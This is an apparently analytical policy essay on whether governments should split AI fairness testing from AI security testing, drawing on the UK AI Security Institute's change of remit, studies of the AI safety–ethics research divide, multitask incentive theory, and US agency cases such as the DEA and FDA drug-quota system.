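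Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Birtwistle accepted that national security is an essential duty and called the action on criminal misuse laudable. But he objected that the government had promised to address a wider set of harms through the AI Security Institute, and it was no longer clear who would do so. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he added that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, as scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain suggested.

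Parts of this dispute are factual. In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's 2024 account of its work counts against both statements. The institute had a programme on societal impacts under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, and it said it was expanding its tests in this area after its work on bias. Records of staff time before and after February 2025 would show how much of this work it gave up.

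Kyle's assurance that his department deals with bias elsewhere looks weak. The first initiative he named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, weeks after he cited it. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The comparison is rough because it omits the department's work on AI assurance and the regulators' budgets, but a short grant scheme cannot replace a permanent testing programme.

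The scheme produced useful tests. One team gave language models nearly identical CVs under different names and asked them to rank the candidates, repeating this 200 times for each role. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a job in human resources, but Asian candidates and men for one in software engineering. DSIT reports that all four projects found some bias in the systems they examined. But the grant funding has ended, so no one is obliged under it to repeat these tests on new models.

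The two sides also disagree about public opinion. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of the institute, while Birtwistle said it was out of step with what the public wants. Neither cited a survey in these statements. Pollsters could describe both kinds of test and ask people who should run them.

From the catastrophic risk side, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) also warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing", because security implies an attacker, and systems can fail without one. Kyle kept loss of human control in the remit, which partly answers this concern. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, feared that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships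 with industry. The government's press release on the renaming also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute studies.

In September 2026, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the gaps between regulators. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with important steps on national security, but finds that no single body coordinates the many regulators that handle AI harms. As a result, some people harmed by AI cannot get redress. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator. Such a regulator could exist alongside a separate security laboratory, so the proposal does not settle who should test models.

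### A divide among researchers

Researchers had formed two camps before governments set up their institutes. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on people, while AI safety studies robustness, control and catastrophic risk. Two studies have tried to measure how separate the two fields are.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. By this measure, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed.

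A network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers linked any two who had written a paper together. Overall, 83.1% of links joined people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic explains it. Suppose that there are 100 links between the fields. The two lower rates then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and

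(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The four-fifths figure therefore leaves out every link that involves a mixed author. Because mixed authors make up 51% of the network, it does not mean that four-fifths of all collaboration happens within a single field. The divide among the remaining authors is still large, since only about half of their links would have stayed within one field if they had chosen co-authors regardless of field.

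Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network. The gap was clearer in another test, where chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

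*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers rather than their authorship. The study collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, research laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The study classed papers that scored below 3 on both measures as "disengaged".

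Of the papers, 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 32 attacked it, 72 set the two fields side by side without much engagement, and 59 did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, working on shared problems while being open about disagreements.

The 95.4% is weaker evidence of a rift than it looks. A paper on a technical flaw in image recognition may have no reason to discuss the other field, and the study has no comparison with two neighbouring fields without a rift. The scores are also uncertain. Agreement between the researchers and the model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers reread the disputed cases alongside the model's reasons.

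From the papers that do engage, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw five opportunities for joint work:

1. Work out what an evaluation can and cannot establish, a question that both fields already ask.
2. Study how safeguards interact. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.
3. Decide how open AI models should be, weighing misuse against the concentration of power.
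4. Study failures that arise when many AI systems interact, even if each is safe alone.
5. Bring public oversight into the race between developers.

The second comes closest to the question of separate evaluators, but hardly any researchers who bring the two fields together work on it. They write mostly about values and governance, so a crossed test of safeguards falls outside their usual subjects. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged ones.

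Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not think bridging the two fields is always best. In their view, separation lets researchers avoid divisive arguments and protects their funding from political polarisation, much as Ball argued for the American institute. But they think it can also leave problems shared by both fields unstudied.

### Did governments copy the split or deepen it?

The main AI ethics conferences began in 2018, five years before the first government institutes, so governments were hiring from a field that had already split. Ball observed that the American institute's staff came mostly from the side concerned with catastrophe. The institute's narrow focus partly reflected that split.

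In Britain, by contrast, a public institute worked on both subjects for about 15 months, which partly bridged the divide among researchers. Kyle, a minister, then took bias out of its remit.

Neither study can show whether such decisions pushed researchers further apart. Roytburg and Miller calculate their figures for 2020 to 2025 as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, five months after the British change and one month after the American one, and papers take longer than that to write and publish. Researchers could test for an effect by calculating the share of links within each field for each year and comparing countries whose institutes dropped bias from their work with countries whose institutes kept it.

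Roytburg and Miller suggest that policy has inherited the divide. They say, for example, that the 2025 International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias. The report is a poor example because it treats bias as a well-established harm, and Birtwistle cited it against Kyle for that reason.

Their data also bear on whether a joint institute could find staff. The network includes 2,328 authors whose papers matched keywords from both fields. A keyword match doesn't establish expertise, and many of them may be expert in only one field, but a government that wanted a joint team would still have plenty of candidates to interview.

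## What does research on government agencies say about splitting and combining goals?

A government that hired a joint team would also have to decide what to reward it for. Economists who study incentives argue that people with two tasks tend to neglect whichever one their superiors cannot measure. Legal scholars and political scientists have applied this idea to multiple-goal agencies, which have two or more aims that can conflict. Their work offers the best general argument for separate evaluators, but it also shows that splitting an agency can move the conflict elsewhere without resolving it.

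### Why agencies neglect what is hard to measure

Suppose a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers will probably spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

In the model, an agent, such as a worker, divides effort among several tasks for a principal, such as an employer. The principal can measure the results only imperfectly, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The agent moves effort between tasks until a little more work on any of them would bring the same return. If one task produces nothing measurable, rewarding another leads the agent to put less effort into the first.

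When there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first, the best reward for the first task is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of extra work on each task rises as the agent does more of that task. *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

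The top line is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the principal should offer no reward for the measured task, or even penalise it. If the two tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how to divide many small tasks between two workers. In their model, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to the other, then reward the first worker more strongly for results. This is the formal case for splitting an agency, and it depends on the two sets of tasks differing in how easy they are to measure.

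*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the model to the US federal government. Congress cannot pay an agency a bonus, but it can hold hostile hearings, change the agency's budget or take away some of its powers. Biber concludes that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with a more measurable one. This can happen even if the staff want what Congress wants and no industry has captured the agency. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) adds that even well-designed incentives can create internal conflict when an organisation has several objectives.

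An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An institute has 100 staff-days a month to divide between goals A and B. Spending *d* days on a goal produces 10√*d* points of public benefit, so each extra day adds less than the one before. The legislature trusts the measurements for A and gives the director full credit for benefits there, but only a quarter of the credit for benefits from B. A director who wants the most credit will give A 16 times as many days as B.

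| | Days on A | Days on B | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Effort follows credit | 94 | 6 | 97.0 | 24.3 | 121.3 |

The institute looks better on the goal that the legislature watches, while the public loses 14% of the total benefit. Giving the neglected goal, B, its own agency with 50 staff-days would recover that loss, but only if somebody also protects the agency's budget. If the legislature then set both agencies' budgets by the same measurements, B's agency would shrink to about six staff-days.

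Biber's main real example is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to manage the national forests for timber and water, then added wildlife, recreation and other goals in 1960 and 1976. Timber is easy to count, and the service judged its managers partly by how much timber they produced. It kept increasing production through the 1980s and was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depends on old forests. But powerful members of Congress also pressed for more logging, and timber sales paid for part of the service's budget. The case fits the theory but doesn't show how much of the neglect came from measurement.

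An agency could try to avoid the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why many do not. Agencies often pay less than private employers, so they rely on a clear mission to attract staff, and they tend to hire from one profession. In the 1950s, more than 90% of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters. A joint AI institute could also come to hire mostly from one group, since the staff of the original American institute came mostly from the side of the field concerned with catastrophe.

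### Which AI goal is harder to measure?

The theory would favour separate AI evaluators if either fairness or catastrophic risk were much harder to measure than the other, but it is not obvious that either is.

Biber distinguishes technical difficulties, such as counting a rare and secretive species, from difficulties that come from values, such as judging the quality of a wilderness. Catastrophic risk evaluation mostly faces technical difficulties, because the attack that testers worry about may never happen and no test can rule out a dangerous capability. Fairness evaluation faces more value-based ones. A tester can easily count how often a model gives Mary and John different advice, but researchers disagree about which differences are unfair.

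In practice, overseers would mostly see simpler numbers that are easy to calculate, such as the refusal rate for harmful requests or the difference in answers when a name is changed. A joint institute might therefore neglect whichever goal its minister cared less about, regardless of which was harder to measure. When Kyle told the British institute to concentrate on security, he gave its managers a reason unrelated to measurement to move staff away from work on bias. After a discrimination scandal, a different minister might push for more work on bias instead, because nobody can see the attacks that an institute has helped to prevent.

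The theory also assumes that the two goals compete. They always compete for staff time, but some work serves both. For example, a set of harmful requests in ten languages would help a misuse tester find weak safeguards and a fairness tester find safeguards that work less well in some languages than in others.

The theory therefore does not explain well the most obvious possible blind spot, the difference between groups in refusals of harmful requests. Singapore's institute led a project that measured such differences between languages, so others cannot be leaving them out only because they are hard to measure, and a more likely reason is that no one has asked for the result.

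### Splitting, commenting and blocking

The simplest remedy is to put the conflicting goals in separate agencies. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Biber, separation lets each agency hire and train people for its own goal without trading it off against the other.

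When goals are split between agencies, somebody may still have to coordinate the agencies. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have different agencies manage logging, mining and grazing on the same land. Their projects would get in each other's way, and a new body to settle the disputes would face the same conflict between goals that the split was meant to remove. An AI model is somewhat like shared land. If a misuse tester wants more refusals of chemistry questions and a fairness tester wants fewer refusals of the same questions in Arabic, the developer has to satisfy both with one model.

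Congress can instead keep the agency whole and have another agency comment on its decisions. Biber calls this the "lobbyist" model, based on research by DeShazo and Freeman on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams. In 1986 Congress required the commission to take more account of comments from fish and wildlife agencies. The commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, particularly when the wildlife agencies were more involved.

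Commenting takes few resources, but the agency that makes the decision can ignore the comments. The commenting agency may also hold back, because criticising another part of the government is politically damaging, especially on a subject that the other agency knows better. This could be a serious weakness in AI evaluation, where a fairness agency without security clearance might not be allowed to read the tests it is supposed to comment on.

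A stronger version gives the second agency power to block decisions, which Biber calls the "regulator" model. The White House budget office does this when it reviews whether the benefits of new federal rules justify their costs. The review process changed almost 90% of the Environmental Protection Agency rules that went through it between 1998 and 2000. But the office's power comes from the president. The Council on Environmental Quality, another White House body, had far less influence on how agencies treated the environment because presidents made it less of a priority.

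Citizens can supply the pressure instead. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the wildlife service about projects that could threaten a listed species, and members of the public can sue an agency that goes ahead despite a finding of serious danger. One study counted more than 73,000 consultations over about five years, of which only about 130 led to such a finding and 18 ended a project. Those figures probably understate the law's effect, because agencies often change their plans once they learn what the wildlife service is likely to say. Lawsuits over the spotted owl forced the Forest Service to cut logging drastically in the Pacific Northwest, after milder pressure had achieved much less.

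Blocking causes the most litigation and delay. Biber recounts that the Port of Oakland in California spent years trying to get permission to dredge the bay, while several agencies with narrow goals each had a veto. Strong outside pressure can also lead an agency to neglect its original job.

Biber chose these cases to illustrate the remedies, so they do not show how often each one succeeds. They do suggest that there are options besides splitting an agency or leaving it whole.

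### Do agencies with several purposes perform worse?

After the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, critics blamed regulatory agencies that also had other duties. Three disasters do not establish a pattern, because people remember only the combined agencies that failed. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) looked for a pattern across 144 US federal agencies.

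Carrigan used ratings from the George W. Bush administration, when the White House budget office worked with agencies to score about 1,000 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. Part of each score measured how far the programme had achieved its goals, from 0 to 100. Carrigan averaged these goal scores for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. Carrigan counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research.

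| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9 points lower than the other two groups combined. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and each agency's political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 17. It was almost the same when Carrigan compared agencies within the same government department.

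The ratings are imperfect because agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher under this Republican administration. The difference in reputation between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, more than the estimated drop from combining purposes. Carrigan's adjustment for politics should remove much of this problem, but it relies on survey ratings that usually covered whole departments, not the agencies inside them.

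A more basic difficulty is that governments do not combine goals at random. They may combine tasks because the tasks are closely connected and hard to carry out, in which case the agency might have scored even lower if Congress had split it. Carrigan recognises that nobody can observe how the same agency would have performed under the other arrangement.

The results also give no sign that multiple-purpose regulators generally do worse at regulation than at their other work. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which regulation suffers because the agency cares more about its other job. The averages could still hide some agencies that neglect regulation and others that neglect their other work.

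Confusion about goals seems to explain part of the gap. In government staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29.1% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32.3% at agencies that did not regulate. Agencies where more staff agreed tended to score higher, but multiple-purpose regulators still scored significantly lower after Carrigan accounted for this.

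Carrigan also tested six other kinds of combination, such as grants or loans with other programmes. Among these, only agencies that combined direct services by federal employees with other work scored significantly lower. This might mean that regulation is unusually hard to combine with other tasks, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. For example, agencies that combined block grants with other programmes had an estimated loss of 7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 16 to a gain of 2.

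### When combining is still better

Despite these results, Carrigan does not recommend splitting every multiple-purpose regulator. Two goals can conflict even when the daily work behind them needs close coordination. Officials from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made this argument when Congress considered taking away its power to supervise banks. They said examining banks gave them information they needed to set interest rates and lend in a crisis.

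Carrigan built a formal model of a politician deciding whether to give two goals to one agency or split them between two. It assumes that officials do their best to achieve what the politician wants, so laziness and capture play no part. A single agency can coordinate the work better, but its staff are less clear about their goals. Combining the goals is better when the gain from coordination exceeds the loss from confusion. The answer also depends on how much the politician values achieving both goals together, and on whether the same outside events tend to affect both.

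Suppose both of the invented institute's goals require the same preparation, such as recruiting testers who speak ten languages. A joint institute does this once, while two separate institutes with 50 days each must both do it. If the preparation takes 10 days, the separate institutes still produce more in total, with 126 points compared to 115 for the lopsided joint institute. If it takes more than about 21 days, the joint institute produces more.

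Even then, goal B gets only about 22 points from the joint institute, compared with 54 from an institute of its own. People who depend mainly on B would still want the split. So even when everyone agrees on the facts, an argument about combining two evaluators may be partly about whose losses matter.

Governments can also keep goals separate within a single agency by using different teams, offices and managers. Carrigan finds that this separation reduces the confusion but also makes coordination harder, so it can remove the advantage that justified combining the goals.

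### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in the United States from 1982. It also sold drilling leases to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the government would divide the service because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate agencies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

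Carrigan studied how the service worked and found the revenue explanation weak, although the case looks ideal for the multitask theory. Revenue arrives every year in dollars, while a safety regulator succeeds when accidents do not happen. But the revenue staff worked almost entirely apart from the offshore staff. The Interior Department had designed the service that way in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, which previously did both jobs, had neglected revenue collection.

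The service's leasing and safety staff worked closely together, and the service put development ahead of safety and the environment. Carrigan attributes that priority mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil, rather than to conflict within the agency. The department had combined the two functions because the two agencies that previously shared the work had failed to coordinate it.

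If Carrigan is right, the break-up removed a revenue conflict that mattered little and risked bringing back the coordination problem of the 1970s. A separate safety agency would also answer to the same politicians. The account relies on one researcher's reading of budgets, hearings and the service's history. Comparing inspections and accidents before and after the break-up would make it more convincing.

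### Consumer protection at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve is a closer comparison for AI, because two of its jobs were meant to protect people. It supervised banks to keep them from collapsing and wrote rules to protect borrowers from unfair loans. These goals can conflict in the short run, since a loan that is bad for the borrower may be profitable for the bank.

In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to prohibit unfair mortgage practices, but the Fed did not use that power for broad new rules until July 2008, when the housing crisis was already under way. Many in Congress concluded that the Fed and other bank regulators had neglected consumers in favour of their core work. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved consumer protection from several agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Carrigan notes that the bureau had a budget of $356 million just over a year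 after its creation.

This supports the theory's prediction about neglect, but many officials at the time also believed that mortgage markets would largely correct themselves. A separate consumer agency run by people with that belief might have been just as slow.

Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks, however, and created a vice chair to give that work more attention. Critics had said that the Federal Reserve might set interest rates in ways that protected struggling banks and hid its own mistakes as their supervisor. Its defenders said that it needed the information from supervision. The same law therefore split off one task and strengthened another inside the same institution. The new bureau is also formally part of the Federal Reserve, although the president appoints its head.

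The bureau's later history shows a risk of separation. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work, and in July Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. A government that wanted to weaken consumer protection could do so without touching bank supervision. Defenders of separate AI evaluators hope that a narrow mission will protect bioweapons testing from political fights over bias, but the same arrangement could leave the fairness evaluator exposed to political attack.

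### What Homeland Security did to other missions

In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress merged 22 agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security. Many of them had duties unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard, for example, also rescues sailors, enforces fishing laws and responds to oil spills.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), argue that the merger drew resources away from these older duties. The agencies received new security responsibilities without enough extra money, so they had to take staff and equipment from other work. The three scholars argue that President George W. Bush supported such a large department partly because it would weaken domestic regulation he did not favour. They also think the reorganisation harmed security itself.

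The claim about Bush's motives is hard to prove, since a president who sincerely wanted better security might have proposed the same department. The claim about resources does not depend on his motives. Congress evidently saw the danger too, because the law that created the department required the Coast Guard's other missions to continue without significant reduction.

This case is the most direct warning against adding fairness to an institute whose main purpose is security. An urgent new goal can take staff from an older one even when both goals are protective and the law requires the agency to keep pursuing both. It also differs from the Forest Service case. If Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast are right, better measurements would not have saved the older missions, because their decline was part of what the president wanted.

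The same law also split the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had both helped immigrants with their applications and enforced immigration law against them. Carrigan cites research that linked the service's competing goals to low morale. Congress divided the service's work among three agencies but put all three in the new department, so the work is separate at the agency level but combined at the department level. American AI evaluation is also both separate and combined, because the centre that tests advanced models and the team that tests face recognition are different groups within NIST.

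### How far the comparison holds

Much of this evidence concerns agencies that regulated an industry while also promoting it or collecting money from it. Such agencies have a reason to be lenient, because strict safety rules can mean fewer leases and less revenue. A fairness evaluator and a catastrophic risk evaluator both look for faults in the same product, and neither gains directly when the other finds nothing. Their goals can still conflict over staff time and how readily a model should refuse, but the conflict is probably milder than in those agencies.

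Carrigan's figures do not test this kind of combination. An agency whose only work was two regulatory programmes with different protective aims would count as one that only regulates. That group had the highest scores, but it contained only 11 agencies.

The British and American AI institutes mostly do research and testing rather than regulation, so Carrigan's results for agencies that mix research with other programmes may be more relevant to them. The estimated effect of mixing was a gain of 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so this is not good evidence that mixing helps or harms.

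The institutes do have one conflict like the offshore regulator's. They rely on developers for voluntary access to new models, so they have a reason not to offend the companies they examine. Separating fairness from catastrophic risk would not remove this conflict, because both evaluators would need the same access. Drug regulation is a better guide to conflicts between protective goals, since safety, the control of dangerous drugs and patients' access to treatment are all meant to protect people.

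## What happened when drug safety, drug control and access sat in different offices?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a health agency, approves medicines and tries to prevent shortages. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, limits how much of certain addictive medicines companies may make, to reduce misuse. Both agencies aim to protect people, but they have disagreed even about whether a shortage exists.

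Two other cases help show how much the separation itself matters. Private wholesalers set the limits on buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, because they feared breaking the DEA's rules. In the case of the painkiller Vioxx, both offices involved belonged to the FDA.

### How production quotas work

DEA sets quotas for Schedule II drugs, which have accepted medical uses but a high potential for abuse. They include morphine, fentanyl and the stimulants in Adderall and Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Wosińska and Graham (2026), in *Bound by Quota*, describe a long chain of decisions:

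1. Manufacturers apply to DEA in the spring for permission to make or buy a substance the following year.
2. The FDA estimates how much of it patients will need. At a meeting held by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a speaker explained that DEA then combines this estimate with other data.
3. DEA sets a national ceiling for each substance, in kilograms, relying heavily on past sales.
4. DEA divides the permitted amount among factories, with separate quotas for making the active ingredient and for buying it to make tablets or injections.
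5. A company that needs more can apply again during the year. If DEA has already allocated the whole ceiling, it must first raise the ceiling through a public process that can take months.

Unused quota expires at the end of the year.

The official goals of DEA's diversion office, which runs the system, are to stop medicines from leaking into illegal markets and to keep legitimate patients supplied. But the office is a small part of a police agency. Wosińska points out in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* that DEA's mission statement stresses enforcement and does not mention medical supply.

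### Two definitions of a shortage

The fullest public examination of how the agencies worked together is *Drug Shortages* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

It found that DEA had missed its own deadlines for setting quotas every year from 2001 to 2014. In 2011 and 2012, manufacturers received their annual quotas about six months late on average, usually just before the year the quotas covered. When manufacturers asked for more during the year, DEA took an average of 58 days to reply. DEA blamed a lack of staff and said manufacturers often sent incomplete applications or revised them.

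The agencies also defined a shortage differently. The DEA saw no shortage as long as quota remained for the substance, whichever products companies chose to make from it. If hospitals could get larger vials of the painkiller hydromorphone but not small ones at the same strength, the DEA would not count that as a shortage. The FDA asked whether one product could replace another in treatment. Some ADHD patients, for example, need both a fast-acting tablet and a slow-release one.

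The DEA also distrusted the FDA's public list of shortages, suspecting that manufacturers reported false shortages to get larger quotas. The FDA replied that it checked each report against sales data and with other manufacturers. Legal restrictions kept the agencies from exchanging companies' confidential information. Their written agreement dated from the 1970s and did not cover shortages.

In 2012, DEA gave out more of the amphetamine quota than usual at the start of the year to see whether manufacturers would still report shortages, but it did not monitor the result.

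### How many shortages did quotas cause?

These failings don't prove that quotas caused shortages. GAO obtained the reasons manufacturers gave the FDA for 40 shortages of Schedule II drugs between January 2010 and June 2013. Manufacturers blamed quotas for seven, and manufacturing delays, limited capacity, poor quality and other problems for the remaining 33. Seven could be too high, because manufacturers have a reason to blame the government rather than their own factories, or too low, because a late quota can prolong a shortage that began for another reason.

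GAO said it could not establish a causal link, and DEA emphasized this in its written reply. GAO also found that about 43% of the shortages of controlled drugs from 2001 to mid-2013 involved drugs in Schedules III to V, which have no quotas. Shortages in Schedules III and IV lasted about as long as those in Schedule II, just under a year on average. Shortages of all kinds of medicines rose in the same period. These comparisons do not adjust for differences between the drugs, but they make it unlikely that quotas were the main cause of most shortages.

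### The stimulant shortage that began in 2022

The agencies then fixed much of what GAO had criticised. In March 2015 they signed a new agreement on sharing information, and in March 2018 they added a rule that DEA must answer FDA's requests for help with shortages within 48 hours. DEA also wrote internal procedures and corrected its records, and GAO marked all its recommendations as implemented.

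In October 2022 the FDA announced a shortage of Adderall. Prescriptions had been rising and an important factory had production problems. Doctors switched patients to other stimulants, and those ran short too.

DEA and the FDA responded in a joint letter that manufacturers had used only about 70% of their amphetamine quota in 2022. But quotas can cause a shortage even when much of the total goes unused. Suppose patients need 90 units of a drug and DEA permits two companies to make 50 each. If Company A's factory breaks down, Company B can still make only 50 units unless DEA raises its quota. Patients would be 40 units short while half the total quota went unused.

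| | Permitted | Able to make | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Company B | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The companies have used 70% of the quota, and patients are 20 units short. If DEA moved 20 units of quota from A to B, the shortage would disappear. According to Wosińska and Graham, DEA generally believes it cannot do this unless A gives up the quota voluntarily. A has good reason to refuse, since its future quotas depend partly on its past production.

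The same 70% could arise if neither company could make any more, in which case quotas would be irrelevant. To tell which happened in 2022, researchers would need each company's quota, output and spare capacity, and much of that information is confidential. The DEA could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of the unused quota belonged to factories that could not use it.

Wosińska and Graham offer indirect evidence that DEA distributed quotas badly. When a widely used brand loses its patent protection, its sales typically fall by 75% to 85% within six months as cheaper copies replace it. Sales of Vyvanse, another ADHD stimulant, fell only modestly after it lost protection in August 2023. Wosińska and Graham infer that DEA gave the quota to the brand's maker instead of its new competitors. That is plausible, though the competitors might also have had trouble starting production.

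A survey suggests that quotas were not the only cause, because many patients had difficulty getting ADHD medicines that had no quotas. *Examining Regulatory Classifications and Social Determinants of Health in Telehealth-Mediated ADHD Prescription* (Aremu, 2026) analysed answers from 141 American adults who took ADHD medicine and used telehealth in late 2023. Of those on controlled stimulants, 75.8% had difficulty getting their medicine, compared with 45.7% of those on medicines without such controls. The 30-point gap reflects everything that differs between the two groups of medicines, including the shortage itself and a ban on refills for Schedule II drugs, so the effect of quotas alone could be much smaller. Thirteen people had bought medicine online without a prescription, and all of them had also had difficulty getting it legally. Strict control may therefore push some patients towards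 the illegal market that DEA is trying to shrink, but 13 people are too few to show how often.

Britain's experience is another reason not to blame DEA for everything. Wosińska and Graham cite it as a country where health authorities lead on controlled medicines and there are no binding national quotas like the American ones. But Britain also had a serious shortage of ADHD medicines from 2023.

### What has changed by 2026?

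Several of DEA's changes after the repairs probably made supply more fragile. In 2023 it cut the stock that most manufacturers could hold from 50% of a year's shipments to 40% or 35%, depending on the type of quota. It also divided quotas into more categories, such as domestic use and export. In 2024 it began making quarterly releases of quotas for buying ingredients, although manufacturers had warned that this would make planning very difficult. It abandoned the plan within months, when delays threatened the supply of morphine.

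These episodes are better evidence about the effects of separation than the missed deadlines are. By then the agencies had a modern agreement that gave the FDA information, and DEA had a deadline for answering the FDA's requests, but DEA could still change the rules without the FDA's consent.

DEA has since loosened some limits. In October 2025 it raised that year's ceiling for one form of amphetamine from 21.2 to 26.5 million grams, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*. DEA denied that patients needed more than the old ceiling allowed and said the increase was for developing new products. It published the 2026 quotas on 5 January, 35 days after the legal deadline (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*).

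On 10 November 2026, DEA published another quota adjustment, for amphetamine, methylphenidate (the stimulant in Ritalin) and hydromorphone. PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas* describes it as an increase. The order's title cites a provision Congress added in 2012 for drugs in shortage, which suggests that DEA now accepts that quotas can matter in a shortage. But the order came seven weeks before the quotas expired, and a batch of active ingredient typically takes three to four months to make, so most of the benefit will probably depend on the 2027 quotas.

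The agencies' critics also disagree with DEA about what to fix next. In May 2026, DEA proposed collecting more data on manufacturers' production schedules. Wosińska and Graham objected, in a letter published by Brookings (2026), that the main problem was the complexity and lateness of DEA's own decisions. Their summary, *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, adds that a quota that holds down sales one year can make the next quota too low, because DEA may treat the lower sales as evidence of lower need.

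In September 2026 Wosińska went further and proposed moving quotas to the FDA, while leaving the DEA to license and investigate companies. The FDA would then be accountable for both shortages and misuse. A commission appointed by President Kennedy recommended something similar in 1963.

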